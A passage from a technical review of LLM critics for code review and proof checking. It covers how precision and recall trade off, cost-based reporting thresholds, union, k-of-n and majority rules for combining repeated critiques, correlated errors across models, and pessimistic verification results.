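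| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | 97.4% → 86.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% | 1.85 → 1.98 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 98.2% → 91.2% | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.88 → 2.22 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning first | 96.5% → 96.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% | 2.10 → 2.81 |

The longer prompt made Gemini stricter but no better at telling correct programs from flawed ones. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by 12 points when it reasoned first, but its d′ barely changed, so most of the gain came from a better-placed threshold. Gemma did get better at telling the programs apart, rejecting far fewer correct modules without missing more bugs. These values of d′ are approximate, because some rest on only two or three missed bugs and the formula assumes that scores for flawed and correct programs have equal spreads. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found very unequal spreads in language models.

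The order of the analysis and the verdict mattered more than whether the critic was asked to reason. Mahmud found that asking for the same step-by-step analysis after the verdict tripled the length of the output without improving accuracy. A developer who wants a better tradeoff between recall and fabricated flaws should therefore have the critic examine the program before giving a verdict, and use instructions about strictness to choose a point along that tradeoff.

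### Deriving the cut from costs

Trębacz and colleagues' formula for the value of a finding also implies where the threshold should be. Let P be the probability that the claim is real, S the saving from a real finding, V the cost of checking the claim and F the harm of a false alarm. Reporting the claim is worthwhile if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

Collecting the terms in P gives P(S + F) > V + F, so the critic should report a claim if

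P > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose checking costs 5 minutes of a programmer's time and a false alarm does harm worth another 10. If a real finding saves 60 minutes, the cut-off is 15/70, or 0.21. If it saves only 20, the cut-off is 15/30, or 0.50. For the critic in the first section whose five possible flaws had chances between 90% and 30% of being real, the net values in minutes are:

| Chance that the claim is real | Net value if S = 60 | Net value if S = 20 |
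|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 13 | −3 |
| 0.3 | 6 | −6 |

The critic should report all five with the larger saving but only the first three with the smaller one, because the last two would reduce the total value from 24 minutes to 15. If a real finding saves less time than it takes to check, the confidence cut-off is above 1, so the critic should never report it, however high its confidence.

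Since S varies from claim to claim, no single threshold on P is best for a whole critique. A possible security hole may be worth mentioning at a probability of 25%, while a possible inefficiency may not be worth mentioning even at 60%. To apply the rule properly, a critic therefore needs an estimate of severity and a calibrated probability. GPT-4.1's average confidence of 95% on the Verilog modules would easily clear either threshold, even though nearly a third of its verdicts were wrong.

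The formula simplifies by treating claims as independent. In practice, a second report of the same bug adds no benefit, and F probably grows with each false alarm because readers lose patience and start skipping real findings.

### Precision first or recall first

People lose patience with a tool that raises many false flaws, and high recall is no use once they stop reading its comments. This is the main argument for putting precision first in tools that people use by choice. Trębacz and colleagues write that people bypass a noisy system, and they deliberately gave up some recall to keep programmers' trust. Roy Choudhary and colleagues reached the same view at Uber, where engineers who saw many false positives began to ignore the comments. Both teams report experience with their own products, and neither gives a controlled comparison of how many people keep using a noisier version.

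For automated checks that grade a model's work during training, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize recall. No person has to read each claim, so V is close to zero and there is no trust to lose. With S at 60 and F at 10, the cut-off falls from 0.21 to 0.14. A missed flaw also does more harm in training than in a single review, because training may reward the model for it and make it more common. The checks can also use extra information about the task, which reduces the need to guess what the programmer intended.

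False alarms in training still do harm if they follow a pattern. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14% of them, the model had invented a requirement. If a training check repeatedly applies the same invented requirement, the trained model can learn to satisfy it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against an over-sensitive check may become overly cautious or stylised. They therefore train the deployed reviewer as a separate task instead of using one verifier for both purposes.

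Human raters who use critiques to produce training data fall between these cases. Like programmers, they can lose patience or believe a fabricated flaw, but the flaws they miss may also affect the model trained on their data. McAleese and colleagues did not settle the best balance between recall and fabricated flaws for this purpose, and no later study appears to have measured it.

The direct experiment would be to collect a separate set of ratings at each operating point, train a model on each set and compare the models. McAleese and colleagues call this "prohibitively expensive". A rater can't judge the same answer afresh at another setting, since someone who has read the longer critique already knows what it says. Contractors typically spent fifty minutes on each answer, so testing the four length settings of FSBS and a control without critiques on 1,000 answers would take more than 4,000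 hours of rating before any training began.

A smaller experiment would measure only how accurately people rate answers with known flaws at each setting. But it would have to assume, as McAleese and colleagues did, that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They note that this assumption could fail if critics introduce consistent biases into the ratings.

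## Rules for combining repeated critiques

When a critic reads the same program five times, some claims appear in all five critiques and others in only one. A developer can score each claim by this count, without token probabilities or a trained scorer. The developer samples n critiques of the same answer, matches claims that describe the same flaw, counts how many critiques contain each claim, and applies a rule to the counts.

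The *union rule* keeps a claim if it appears in any of the critiques. A *k-of-n rule* keeps a claim only if it appears in at least k of the n critiques. *Majority voting* is a k-of-n rule in which k is more than half of n.

### An example with five critiques

If each critique independently makes a given claim with probability p, the chance that at least k of n critiques make it is

P(kept) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n

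where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j critiques out of n.

Suppose a program has 4 real flaws, and a critique finds each of them with probability 0.5. There are also 20 fabricated flaws that the critic might raise, each with probability 0.1. One critique then makes 2 correct claims and 2 false ones on average, for a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.50. (Precision in this example is the ratio of the expected counts.) With five critiques, the 2-of-5 rule keeps a given fabricated flaw with probability

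1 − 0.9^5 − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4 = 0.081

so about 1.6 of the 20 get through. The other rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Real flaws kept | Fabricated flaws kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critique | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Union of five | 3.88 | 8.19 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 2-of-5 | 3.25 | 1.63 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 3-of-5 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

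The union rule finds nearly every real flaw but quadruples the number of fabricated ones. The 3-of-5 rule has the same recall as a single critique with less than a tenth as many fabricated flaws, and the 2-of-5 rule has both higher recall and fewer fabricated flaws than a single critique. Repetition therefore improves the tradeoff between recall and fabrication, and the choice of k, the minimum number of critiques that must report a flaw, sets the balance between them.

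This works only because the real flaws recur more often than the fabricated ones. If q is the probability that a critique raises a given fabricated flaw, then raising a claim's count by one multiplies the odds that the claim is real by

p(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − p)

which is 9 in the example. A claim that appears in exactly one of the five critiques is real 9% of the time, compared with 46% for two critiques and 89% for three. If p and q are equal, the factor is 1 and the count carries no information. If fabricated flaws recur more often than real ones, the factor is below 1 and the most popular claims are the least reliable.

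Developers sometimes use "majority voting" for rules that require less than a majority. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a reviewer called Bugbot that originally read each code change eight times. *Bug bot efficiency*, a post on the company's forum, quotes Cursor's description of a "majority voting" step that removed bugs found in only one pass. That is a 2-of-8 rule, whereas a majority would require five passes. In the example, 2-of-8 gives a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.51, while 5-of-8 gives a recall of 0.36 and a precision of 0.99.

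### Matching the claims

Two critiques rarely describe a flaw in the same words, so the count depends on how a developer decides whether two claims match. Comparing their locations takes the least compute. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of code-review models, matches findings to reference comments if they concern the same file, are within five lines of each other and have compatible types. Rules of this kind settle about 70% of cases, and a language model judges the rest. The same test could match claims between critiques.

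Two unrelated complaints can concern the same line. Song used a scoring rule that gave three points for a shared line number and required only two for a match, so a review could get credit for a planted error by making a different complaint about that line. The rule also gave points for shared keywords. The descriptions of the planted errors were in Korean, but in one run 20 of 30 reviews by the model that wrote the material were in English, so correct findings may have gone unmatched.

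Paina and colleagues combined all three approaches. They first computed six similarity measures for each pair of findings, including line overlap, closeness of meaning and shared names in the code. Any pair that scored high enough on at least one measure went to a language model, which decided whether fixing the root cause of either problem would also fix the other. On a test set with 67 true matches among 17,177 pairs, this procedure had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 97.6%.

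Accurate matching was expensive. Merging ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 and cost $1,007, while the runs themselves cost only about $150. Accurate matching of pairs can also still produce inaccurate groups. If claim A matches B and B matches C, the team's method puts all three in one group, even when A and C are different flaws.

A wrong split lowers a claim's count. If the matcher assigns each mention of a real flaw to the right group 80% of the time, the effective probability in the example drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and the recall of the 3-of-5 rule drops from 0.50 to 0.32. Under the union rule, a wrong split means the reader sees the same flaw twice. Model judges may be prone to this error. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and in both disagreements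 it had rejected a true match.

Wrongly merging different complaints raises the number of critiques that appear to agree. Suppose the matcher groups five different fabricated complaints because they all concern the same function. Each critique has a 41% chance of making at least one of them, so the group passes the 3-of-5 rule 33% of the time. Each complaint alone would pass only 0.9% of the time. If the matcher merges two real flaws, the final description may mention only one of them.

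### Letting a model write the merged critique

A developer can avoid pairwise matching by asking a language model to combine all the critiques into one. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) call their version Multi-Review in *SWR-Bench*, a code review benchmark. It puts n reviews of a code change into one prompt and asks the model to discard the mistaken points and combine the valid ones into a single report. Generating the reviews in parallel took about 39 seconds, and merging five of them took another 13.

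This approach has no explicit k, so a developer can't adjust the balance between recall and fabricated flaws by changing a number. The merging model may keep a persuasive claim that only one critique made, or drop one that all five made. The model also evaluates the claims as it merges them, so any improvement could come from this second evaluation and not from the repetition. Zeng and colleagues also ran the merging step on a single review, which helps to separate the two effects.

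The merging model can follow an explicit rule. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, a "meta-reviewer" merges comments that several reviewers made and removes comments that only one reviewer made, which amounts to a 2-of-n rule. Merging can still lose real flaws. The code-auditing system mentioned above found one known vulnerability and then dropped it while consolidating its findings.

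### Where the binomial example breaks down

The example assumes that fabricated flaws vary from one critique to the next, that every real flaw has a fair chance of appearing, and that real flaws are individually more common than fabricated ones. The table shows recall and precision when each assumption fails in turn:

| Assumption | One critique | Union of five | 2-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
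| Original example | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.97, 0.32 | 0.81, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.92 |
| Same two fabricated flaws in every critique | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.97, 0.66 | 0.81, 0.62 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Two of the four real flaws never found | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.19 | 0.41, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.85 |
| Each real flaw found with probability 0.1 | 0.10, 0.17 | 0.41, 0.17 | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.01, 0.17 |

If the critic repeats the same two fabricated flaws every time, no rule can remove them without also removing real flaws. A stricter rule then lowers precision because it discards only real flaws, so the union rule is the best of the four. In a milder and probably more realistic case, one fabricated flaw appears every time and ten others each appear with probability 0.1. A single critique looks the same as before, but the precision of the 3-of-5 rule is 0.65 instead of 0.92.

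If the critic never finds two of the four real flaws, recall can't exceed 0.50, but voting still removes fabricated flaws. The developer may then mistake agreement among the critiques for evidence that they found every real flaw.

When real and fabricated flaws are equally rare, every rule has a precision of 0.17, the share of real flaws among the 24 possible claims.

Critiques can also report real flaws rarely and fabricated ones even more rarely. Huang and colleagues use the union rule, which they call *pessimistic verification*, to check mathematical proofs for this reason. They argue that current models are unlikely to notice an error in a proof, but usually have sound reasons when they report one. Suppose each critique independently finds an error with probability 0.3. The union of five critiques finds it 83% of the time, but a 3-of-5 majority finds it only 16% of the time. Adding more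 critiques makes the majority rule worse, and a 5-of-9 majority finds the error only 10% of the time.

One rule rejects a proof if any critique rejects it. The rule uses only verdicts on whole proofs, so critiques can reject a proof for different reasons and there is no need to match the flaws they report. But every kind of false claim then counts towards rejection. A critic that wrongly rejects 5% of sound proofs in a single attempt would reject 23% of them after five independent attempts.

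### How much repeated critiques overlap

Real critics don't find every flaw with the same probability. If two of the four flaws in the example had probability 0.9 and the other two 0.1, one critique would still have a recall of 0.50, but the union of five would reach only 0.70 and the 2-of-5 rule only 0.54.

The runs that Paina and colleagues merged show this kind of variation. On average, a second run repeated 57% of the first run's findings for Luna and 63% for Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta. The team then tried to model how many of Luna's findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on up to ten. A binomial model with one probability for all findings fit badly, since even its best fit implies that almost none would appear in all ten runs.

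A *stable-beta process*, in which a stable core of findings recurs in most runs while rare new ones keep appearing without limit, fitted much better. Its fitted values imply that about 550 of the 7,472 distinct findings, real and false, appeared in all ten runs and nearly 3,000 in only one. The number of distinct findings was still growing, from 5,689 after five runs to 7,472 after ten. A repository has a finite number of bugs, so if this growth never stopped, almost everything the union rule added would eventually be false.

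Zeng and colleagues found that results varied even more between runs. Their benchmark contains about 950 changes that human reviewers had requested. Most models found more than 130 of them in a single run, but only 27 appeared in all five runs of one model. A strict k-of-n rule would have discarded most of the correct findings.

Different models tend to find the same real flaws. Paina and colleagues counted how many of nine Luna runs had found each bug that maintainers later fixed. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that none had. In Song's experiment, a review by the model that wrote the material found 56 of 150 planted errors, and a review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, fewer than the 96 or so expected if the two reviews had been independent.

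### How often models share mistakes

The union rule adds less when critiques find the same real flaws, and voting becomes less reliable when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

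*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Confidence may not reveal the shared errors. In an exploratory comparison on 46 questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

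A common way to express this dependence is the *effective number of votes*,

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. With ρ at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/ρ, about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a prediction of 99.99% for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

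Two other studies of judge panels estimate similar numbers of independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten judges at 3.51 independent votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026), which validates labels for online shops, puts 21 judges at about 2.6. Correlated votes can still be useful, since the SynthAVE panel beat each of its members. But in Kohli's tests, the best single judge beat the panel on two of three datasets and roughly tied with it on the third.

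Most of these judges chose from a short list of answers, so they could easily make the same mistake. A critic writing freely has many more ways to be wrong, so its fabricated flaws may recur less often. Even so, *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw. Whether voting helps a critic depends on how often fabricated claims recur compared with real ones, which none of these figures measures directly.

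### Making the critiques differ

Developers can try to make fabricated flaws vary more between critiques. Random sampling provides some variation, and Bugbot added more by shuffling the code changes before each pass. *Building a better Bugbot*, a summary on Cursor's forum, calls the combination of shuffling and voting surprisingly effective but gives no figures. Shuffling could plausibly help because it gives each part of the change a chance to appear near the start of the input, and because a false claim that depends on one particular order should appear in few passes.

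Another option is to direct each pass to a different part of the answer. In Huang and colleagues' *progressive* method, the critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error. With three levels, this takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks. The method suits the union rule but not majority voting, because an error in one line falls within only three of the seven passages checked, so it would rarely get the four votes that a majority requires.

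Changing the model seems to help more than changing the prompt. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. In Song's reviews, two sessions of the same model under the same conditions shared 52% to 62% of the findings that either made. Starting a fresh session and withholding the original request left the overlap at 60%, but switching to a different model lowered it to between 37% and 46%. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted across changes of model family, prompt style and training seed.

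A second model may be especially useful against false claims caused by gaps in one model's knowledge. Song classified 187 of 1,995 false findings by outside reviewers as effects of the reviewer's training. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that some feature or tool did not exist. A model that has never encountered a tool will probably make the same claim in every sample, so its repeated critiques would confirm a mistake that a model familiar with the tool would not make.

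Variety makes real flaws recur less often too, so voting can discard more of them. In Song's experiment, two models' reviews together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, but only 35 appeared in both, so requiring both models to agree would keep just 23% of the 150. If one model is much better than the others, requiring agreement can remove the flaws that only the better model can find.

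## Experiments with repeated critiques in code review and proof checking

Researchers have tested repeated critiques mainly in code review and proof checking. In code review, they have mostly merged several reviews into one, while in proof checking they have mostly counted verdicts on whole proofs or single steps.

### Merging ten reviews of a code change

Zeng and colleagues built SWR-Bench from 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had requested changes to 500 of them, an average of 1.9 changes each, and had requested none to the other 500. A language model decides whether each comment by an AI reviewer matches a requested change, and comments that don't match any count as false.

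The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each pull request ten times and then merge its own ten reviews. The merged reviews had a recall of 30.44% and an F1 of 21.91%, which together determine their precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 21.91 × 30.44 ÷ (60.88 − 21.91) ≈ 17.1%

| | One review | Ten reviews merged |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 13.91% | 30.44% |
| Precision | 16.88% | about 17.1% |
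| F1 | 15.25% | 21.91% |
| Requested changes found | about 132 | about 289 |
| False comments | about 650 | about 1,400 |

Recall more than doubled at the same precision, but the number of false comments also more than doubled. A programmer who could tolerate one false comment per pull request but not two would therefore prefer the single review.

The low precision partly reflects the benchmark's design, because half of its 1,000 pull requests needed no changes. The published figures imply that in a single review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 650 of 1,100 false comments were on that half. On the other half, about a third of its comments matched a change that human reviewers had requested. Some of the unmatched comments may also describe real flaws that those reviewers missed.

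Zeng and colleagues didn't test a single Flash review with a prompt that asks for more comments, so their results don't show whether merging reviews gives a better tradeoff between precision and recall than writing a longer list in one pass. Single reviews by different models suggest that precision falls only slowly on this benchmark as recall rises. GPT-5 had a recall of 35.93% at a precision of 14.69%, and GPT-4o had 27.78% at 14.13%. The merged Flash reviews beat GPT-4o on both measures but had lower recall than GPT-5. A critic's extra claims are usually less reliable than its first ones, so a longer single review would probably have lost some precision. Merging therefore probably improved the tradeoff, but by an unknown amount.

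Merging reviews compares more favorably when cost is considered. Five merged Flash reviews cost $0.0037 per pull request and gave an F1 of 20.48%, while one Gemini 2.5 Pro review cost $0.0059 and gave 19.38%. Merging five Pro reviews raised F1 to 23.84%. Flash gained 5.2 points of F1 from the first five reviews but only 1.4 from the next five. Zeng and colleagues recommend stopping at five because the cost keeps rising in proportion to the number of reviews.

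Ten independent reviews with Flash's single-review recall would together find 78% of the requested changes if all were equally easy to find, but the merged reviews found only 30%. The merging model may have caused some of the shortfall by discarding findings, but many of the requests were also hard to anticipate. Averaged over several models, single reviews found 55% of the requested corrections to a program's logic but only 19% of requests to solve a problem differently, which are often matters of taste.

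A strict vote would have lost far more, since only 27 requested changes appeared in all five runs of one model. Different models agreed only slightly more often, with 36 requested changes appearing in every model's review. *AACR-Bench* (2026), another code-review benchmark, reports a similar pattern. Its three models had only 11 valid comments in common, and many comments came from a single model.

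The causes of false comments in single reviews may explain why merging didn't raise precision. Zeng and colleagues read 100 such comments about program behavior, all from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these, 48 failed to account for the surrounding code. One warned that unpacking a variable could cause an error, although the same change had already made that variable a tuple, which is safe to unpack. Another 13 came from missing knowledge of the project's conventions. A model that lacks a piece of knowledge is likely to make the same mistake in every run, and it may keep that mistake when it merges the reviews. A further 16 comments were too vague to act on, and these should be easier to remove during merging.

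According to Cursor's *Bug bot efficiency*, an early version of Bugbot voted across eight shuffled passes, then wrote one description for each surviving group of claims, removed unwanted categories such as compiler warnings, and used a validator model to catch false positives.

In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that the share of Bugbot's reported bugs that programmers resolved before merging their changes rose from 52% when it left beta in July 2025 to 78% more recently. Zhao treats the unresolved bugs as false positives, though programmers also leave real bugs unfixed. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of voting, because Cursor published no comparison without the voting step. *Building a better Bugbot* attributes the biggest improvement to a later design in which the model chooses where to investigate.

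### The union rule on code with hidden tests

Dong's auditing experiments use hidden tests to determine which programs are defective, which avoids the problem of incomplete human reviews. On short Python functions, one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective functions. The union of eight readings flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of the correct functions. The gains in recall were shrinking, but the eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points.

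Pooling twenty readings by three model families raised recall to 48.2%, but also raised the share of correct functions flagged to 36.0%. This recall is only slightly higher than the roughly 47% expected from taking Terra's eight readings and flagging further functions at random until 36.0% of the correct ones were flagged.

The union rule did little better on scientific code. With the task reworded to focus on one step of a problem, one reading flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones, and eight readings flagged 72.8% and 36.0%. Adding random flags to the single reading until it also flagged 36.0% of correct programs would have caught about 69% of the defective ones. The difference between 69% and 72.8% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the eight-reading recall, which ranges from 59% to 87%.

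Using a better auditor improved detection more than adding readings did. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra flagged 11.5 percentage points more of the defective short functions than Terra did (95% interval 2.9 to 21.3), and the two flagged correct functions at almost the same rate. Dong labels this comparison exploratory, but this kind of result would indicate an outward shift in the trade-off curve between recall and false flags.

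### Majority votes compared with longer reasoning

Hard2Verify, the proof-checking benchmark by Pandit and colleagues, directly compares repeating a quick check with making one check longer. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent competition problems. Mathematicians labeled all 1,860 steps and judged 780 incorrect. They graded strictly, so a step that relied on an earlier mistake also counted as incorrect.

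The team sampled 32 checks of each solution from gpt-oss-20B at its lowest reasoning effort. It then repeatedly drew between 4 and 16 of these checks and took a majority vote on each step. The votes barely changed balanced F1, whereas a single check at higher effort raised it substantially:

| Model | Balanced F1 at low effort | Balanced F1 at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 |
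| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 |

GPT-5 also improved, by 12.3% in relative terms. The comparison doesn't control for the number of tokens each approach used, but adding votes changed the results so little that a few more would hardly have closed the gap. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a proof has to be followed step by step, so spending more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings.

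Balanced F1 alone can't show whether longer reasoning made a critic better at separating flawed work from sound work, because a better-placed decision threshold can also raise the score. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B's published scores imply that it accepted 93% of correct steps and caught 57% of incorrect ones. If it accepted 97% of correct steps at low effort, its balanced F1 of 59.69 there would mean that it caught 43% of incorrect ones. In that case d′, which measures how well a critic separates the two kinds of work, would be about 1.7 at both effort levels, and longer reasoning would only have made the model stricter. If it instead accepted 93% at low effort, d′ would have risen from about 1.3 to 1.7, a real improvement.

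Longer reasoning also seemed to help OpenAI's code reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that extra budget mostly reduced false alarms. Since a small budget already recovered many of the serious issues, this would shift the curve trading recall against false alarms outward.

However, the test set contained only issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. If the newer reviewer raised a different issue after longer reasoning, the team couldn't tell whether it was real without more human checking. The test therefore supports the finding about recall better than the one about false alarms. When the team reduced the budget, recall also fell faster on model-written code than on human code, so the savings from a small budget may not be worth the missed issues when checking AI-written programs.

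### When a single objection should count

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that taking the majority of an odd number of independent votes raises a critic's acceptance rate if it starts above one half and lowers it if it starts below.

Dong's results show how much this matters for defects that a critic flags in fewer than half of its readings. The defective short functions that Terra flagged at least once in eight readings received a flag in only 36% of those readings on average (10.7 ÷ 30.0). At most 17% of all defective functions could have received five or more flags, so a majority rule would have lost at least 13 of the 30 percentage points of recall that the union rule achieved.

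On the scientific code, a majority rule looks much more promising. Among programs flagged at least once, defective ones were flagged in 85% of readings on average and correct ones in 55%. Requiring agreement should therefore remove a larger share of the false flags than of the real ones. Dong doesn't report results for that rule, and the averages aren't enough to calculate its exact operating point.

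Huang and colleagues argue that critics seldom notice errors in proofs but are usually right when they object. If so, proof checking suits the union rule, which rejects a proof if any check raises an objection. In their preliminary experiment on olympiad proofs, this rule improved performance steadily as the number of checks grew, while majority voting left it almost unchanged.

An objection can also come from a different model. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI systems searching for proofs, a Gemini verifier approved three of twelve attempts that a GPT verifier rejected. It described one of the three as complete and mathematically rigorous. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution to an open problem three times. A single rejection was enough to stop each announcement, although according to the study, any rule stricter than accepting a proof on one approval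 would have worked.

A stricter prompt can also correct a critic that accepts too many flawed proofs. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompts, using the majority of five verdicts from the same small Qwen model to judge each proof. With the most lenient prompt, the majority accepted 99.9% of correct proofs, but only 18.3% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strictest prompt, it accepted 87.1% of correct proofs, and 57.6% of the proofs it accepted were correct. For every 100 correct proofs in the test set, the majority accepted about 447 flawed proofs with the lenient prompt and about 64 with the strict one.

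Combining different judges was less effective. Mahdavi and colleagues also averaged several judges' scores to choose the best of eight proofs, but the average generally did not beat the best individual judge. Averaging lets several lenient judges outweigh the one that found an error, so this result doesn't contradict the case for acting on a single objection.

### Three forms of pessimistic verification

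The *simple* form of pessimistic verification sends the whole proof to the critic several times and rejects it if any check reports a serious error. The *vertical* form divides the proof into passages of up to a set number of lines. The critic sees the complete proof each time but checks only one passage, so each passage gets one detailed check. The *progressive* form checks the whole proof first, then halves and quarters, and stops at the first error. A minimum passage length prevents it from splitting short proofs into fragments.

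In all three forms, the prompt tells the critic to accept a proof whose only problems are minor and easy to fix. This should keep nitpicks from causing rejections, which is especially important when a single negative check is enough to reject a proof.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on 300 olympiad proofs that people had graded out of seven, counting only proofs with full marks as correct. When GPT-5-mini checked each whole proof once, it accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs and had a balanced F1 of 0.780, which implies that it caught 67.5% of the flawed ones. The progressive method accepted 85.7% of the correct proofs and caught 84.2% of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 0.849.

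If half of the proofs were flawed, precision would fall from 90% to 85%. A developer who wants to catch as many bad proofs as possible may accept that in exchange for 17 more percentage points of recall. The tradeoff is less attractive if only one proof in ten is flawed, because precision would then fall from 49% to 40%.

The progressive method also did nearly as well as a much larger number of complete checks:

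| Model and method | Balanced F1 | Equivalent output tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 3,000 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini, simple with 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,700 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive | 0.85 | 7,100 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | 3,100 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, simple with 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,700 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive | 0.79 | 11,700 | $0.0049 |

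Some of the savings come from stopping early, so they depend on how often the critic finds an error. A proof in which it finds none goes through every level. On a collection of mostly sound proofs, the progressive method would therefore use more compute per proof than it did in these experiments.

### Better ranking or a better-placed cut

GPT-5-mini's results improved through both better discrimination and a stricter threshold. Its d′ rose from about 1.88 with one check to about 2.07 with the progressive method. If d′ had stayed at 1.88, moving the threshold to the best place for balanced F1 would have raised the score from 0.780 to about 0.826, two-thirds of the improvement to 0.849. This division is rough because the calculation assumes normal score distributions with equal spreads, but it suggests that most of the gain came from making a lenient critic stricter.

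The remaining third is still useful. If the critic had rejected additional proofs at random until it accepted only 85.7% of the correct ones, it would have caught about 70% of the flawed proofs, up from 67.5%. The progressive method caught 84.2%, so its extra objections were much more informative than the extra flags in Dong's experiments.

Huang and colleagues found that the simple and progressive forms of pessimistic verification gave a higher balanced F1 on all three of their datasets than longer reasoning by GPT-5-mini with the same number of tokens. This is consistent with the Hard2Verify result, because there longer reasoning beat *majority* voting, not pessimistic verification. The comparison doesn't settle whether pessimistic verification ranks proofs better than longer reasoning does, because its strictness also raises balanced F1. Giving the longer-reasoning critic a stricter prompt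 might reduce the difference.

A cleaner test sets the same limit on the share of valid solutions that each method may reject. Nie and colleagues ran this test with repeated verdicts, scoring each solution by the fraction of verdicts that rejected it and choosing the rejection threshold afterwards. On solutions from Hard2Verify, with neither method allowed to reject any valid solution, GPT-5-mini caught 66.3% of the invalid ones with a single verdict and 82.9% with voting. On research-level problems, with up to 10% of valid solutions allowed to be rejected, voting raised the share of invalid solutions caught from 42.7% to 49.2%.

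Repetition therefore moved the curve outward in these tests, though by very different amounts. The team chose the cuts using known labels, which somewhat favours voting because it has more cuts to choose from. The gain also levelled off as the number of verdicts increased, because after enough samples the critic's rejection rate for each proof is well estimated and further votes barely change it.

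This also explains why repeating a critic's checks can help even when majority voting doesn't. If checks reject most flawed proofs 20% or 30% of the time and sound proofs 2% of the time, the number of rejections separates the two groups well, but a majority vote accepts nearly all of both. The union rule instead rejects a proof if any check does. Nie and colleagues treat this as one possible threshold, and a developer with labeled proofs can do better by choosing a threshold that suits the critic.

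### Correct proofs that the critic rejected

The fall in GPT-5-mini's acceptance of correct proofs, from 92.3% to 85.7%, looks like a rise in false alarms. But some of those proofs were not correct. Huang and colleagues read cases in which the progressive method had rejected a proof with full marks, and sorted them by what the critic had found:

| Model | Cases read | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error |
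|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A critical error here is either an error that invalidates the proof or a gap that would be difficult to fill. The "nonsense" objections are fabricated flaws, and the minor errors are close to nitpicks. Only 2 of GPT-5's 20 apparent false alarms were fabricated flaws, compared with 18 of Qwen's. The difference is clear even with such small samples, because the 95% intervals are about 1% to 32% for GPT-5 and 68% to 99% for Qwen.

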